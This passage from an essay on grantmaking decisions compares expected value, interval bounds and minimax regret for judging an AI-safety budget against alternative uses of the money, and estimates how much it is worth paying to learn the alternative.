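| Maximin | Fund safety | Fund safety | Fund safety |

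The methods give the most divergent results for the 320x budget because they treat the small chance of a 1,000x alternative differently. Interval bounds are the easiest to defend and should come first, as they sometimes settle the matter. When they don't, expected value is the better guide for someone who wants to do the most good over many decisions, provided the answer holds across a wide range of probabilities. Manski argues for minimax regret on the grounds that the resulting choice is never very far from the best one. That is attractive to a funder with a single large decision and no idea of the odds, but less so when the funder can say that one of the extremes is very unlikely, as we can when the money came from a finance ministry.

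Minimax regret is also a rule for deciding what to do with money a funder still has. Once the funder has spent the $100 million, it can no longer divide the money, and an evaluator needs either bounds or probabilities to judge whether it was well spent.

### When errors move together

Many of the uncertainties affect both the safety budget and its alternative. Suppose a healthy year is worth between $CG 50,000 and $CG 200,000. The 320x budget could then be worth between 160x and 640x, and health grants at the bar between 500x and 2,000x. These ranges overlap, but the same price applies to both, so the health grants do about three times as much good at every price. If the ranges were treated as independent, the minimax regret rule would put 7 percent of the money into safety, when the correct share is zero.

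The simple formula for the share assumes that the worst case for one option can coincide with the best case for the other. When they can't coincide, the analyst has to compare the two options in each possible state of the world. If one option is at least as good in every state, and better in some, it is the better choice even if their ranges of value overlap.

Comparing the expected values of two options requires only their averages. Suppose safety work is equally likely to be worth 100x or 540x, and the alternative is equally likely to be worth 50x or 450x. Safety is ahead by 70x on average, whether or not the two values are correlated. If they rise and fall together, safety is always better. If one is high whenever the other is low, safety is better only half the time, and the wrong choice gives up 350x if it is safety or 490x if it is the alternative.

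The value of safety spending and the value of its alternative could move together or in opposite directions. A funder with good judgement probably chooses good safety projects and would also have chosen good alternatives, which makes the values move together. Uncertainty about AI timelines may move them in opposite directions, because if dangerous AI arrives soon, safety work could be worth more, while a child saved from malaria may gain fewer years of life.

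### When is it worth finding out?

Learning what the money would have paid for is useful only if the answer might change a decision. A funder using the 90, 9 and 1 percent odds would fund the 320x budget without investigating. Knowing the true alternative would change that decision only if the alternative were health grants, which has a 1 percent chance, and switching would then gain 680x. The expected gain from knowing is therefore 6.8x, or $CG 680 million on the $100 million. If the same budget pays for the investigation, a perfect answer is worth up to about $2.1 million.

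| Safety budget | Choice without investigating | Expected gain from knowing the alternative | Most worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | The alternative | 2.7x | $12 million |
| 20x | Safety, by a hair | 17x | $46 million |
| 320x | Safety | 6.8x | $2.1 million |
| 4,600x | Safety | 0 | 0 |

Information is worth most when the two options are nearly level. A funder with a budget at 20x could sensibly give up almost half of it for a perfect answer, while one at 4,600x should not spend anything. (A real investigation rarely gives a perfect answer, so these are upper limits.)

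The benefit of learning the true values also depends on how they are correlated. In the example where safety is worth 100x or 540x, learning them gains nothing if the values of safety and the alternative rise and fall together, because safety is worth more in both cases. If one is high when the other is low, learning which case applies gains 175x on average.

A funder that follows minimax regret will pay far more for information than one that maximizes expected value. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) measures the value of information by how much it reduces the worst regret. For the 320x budget, complete knowledge of the alternative would cut the worst regret from $CG 21.7 billion to zero. That reduction is about 32 times the expected gain of $CG 680 million, because health grants were unlikely and minimax regret does not weight outcomes by their probability.

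Funders already buy information when it can improve later grants. GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* describes 18 such grants in 2025, totaling about $39 million, or around 9 percent of its grantmaking that year. Funders also leave questions open when the answer wouldn't matter, as Open Philanthropy did with the value of a healthy year of life in rich countries.

Splitting a budget can also be a way to learn. Manski suggests that a planner who faces the same choice every year should divide the money, observe the results and adjust the shares. This works for tuberculosis tests, whose results show up within months. A safety funder would learn much less, because nobody can observe a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk.

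It is often easier to find out what the money would otherwise have paid for than what the safety work achieved. Minutes of a board meeting may show which proposal came second, and a ministry's records may show where it moved unspent money in earlier years. Finding this out after the payment can only improve later decisions, and by then the people involved may have forgotten, or may never have known, what they would have done instead. A funder can avoid most of the problem by writing down its next-best use of the money, and roughly how good it is, on the day it approves the safety budget.
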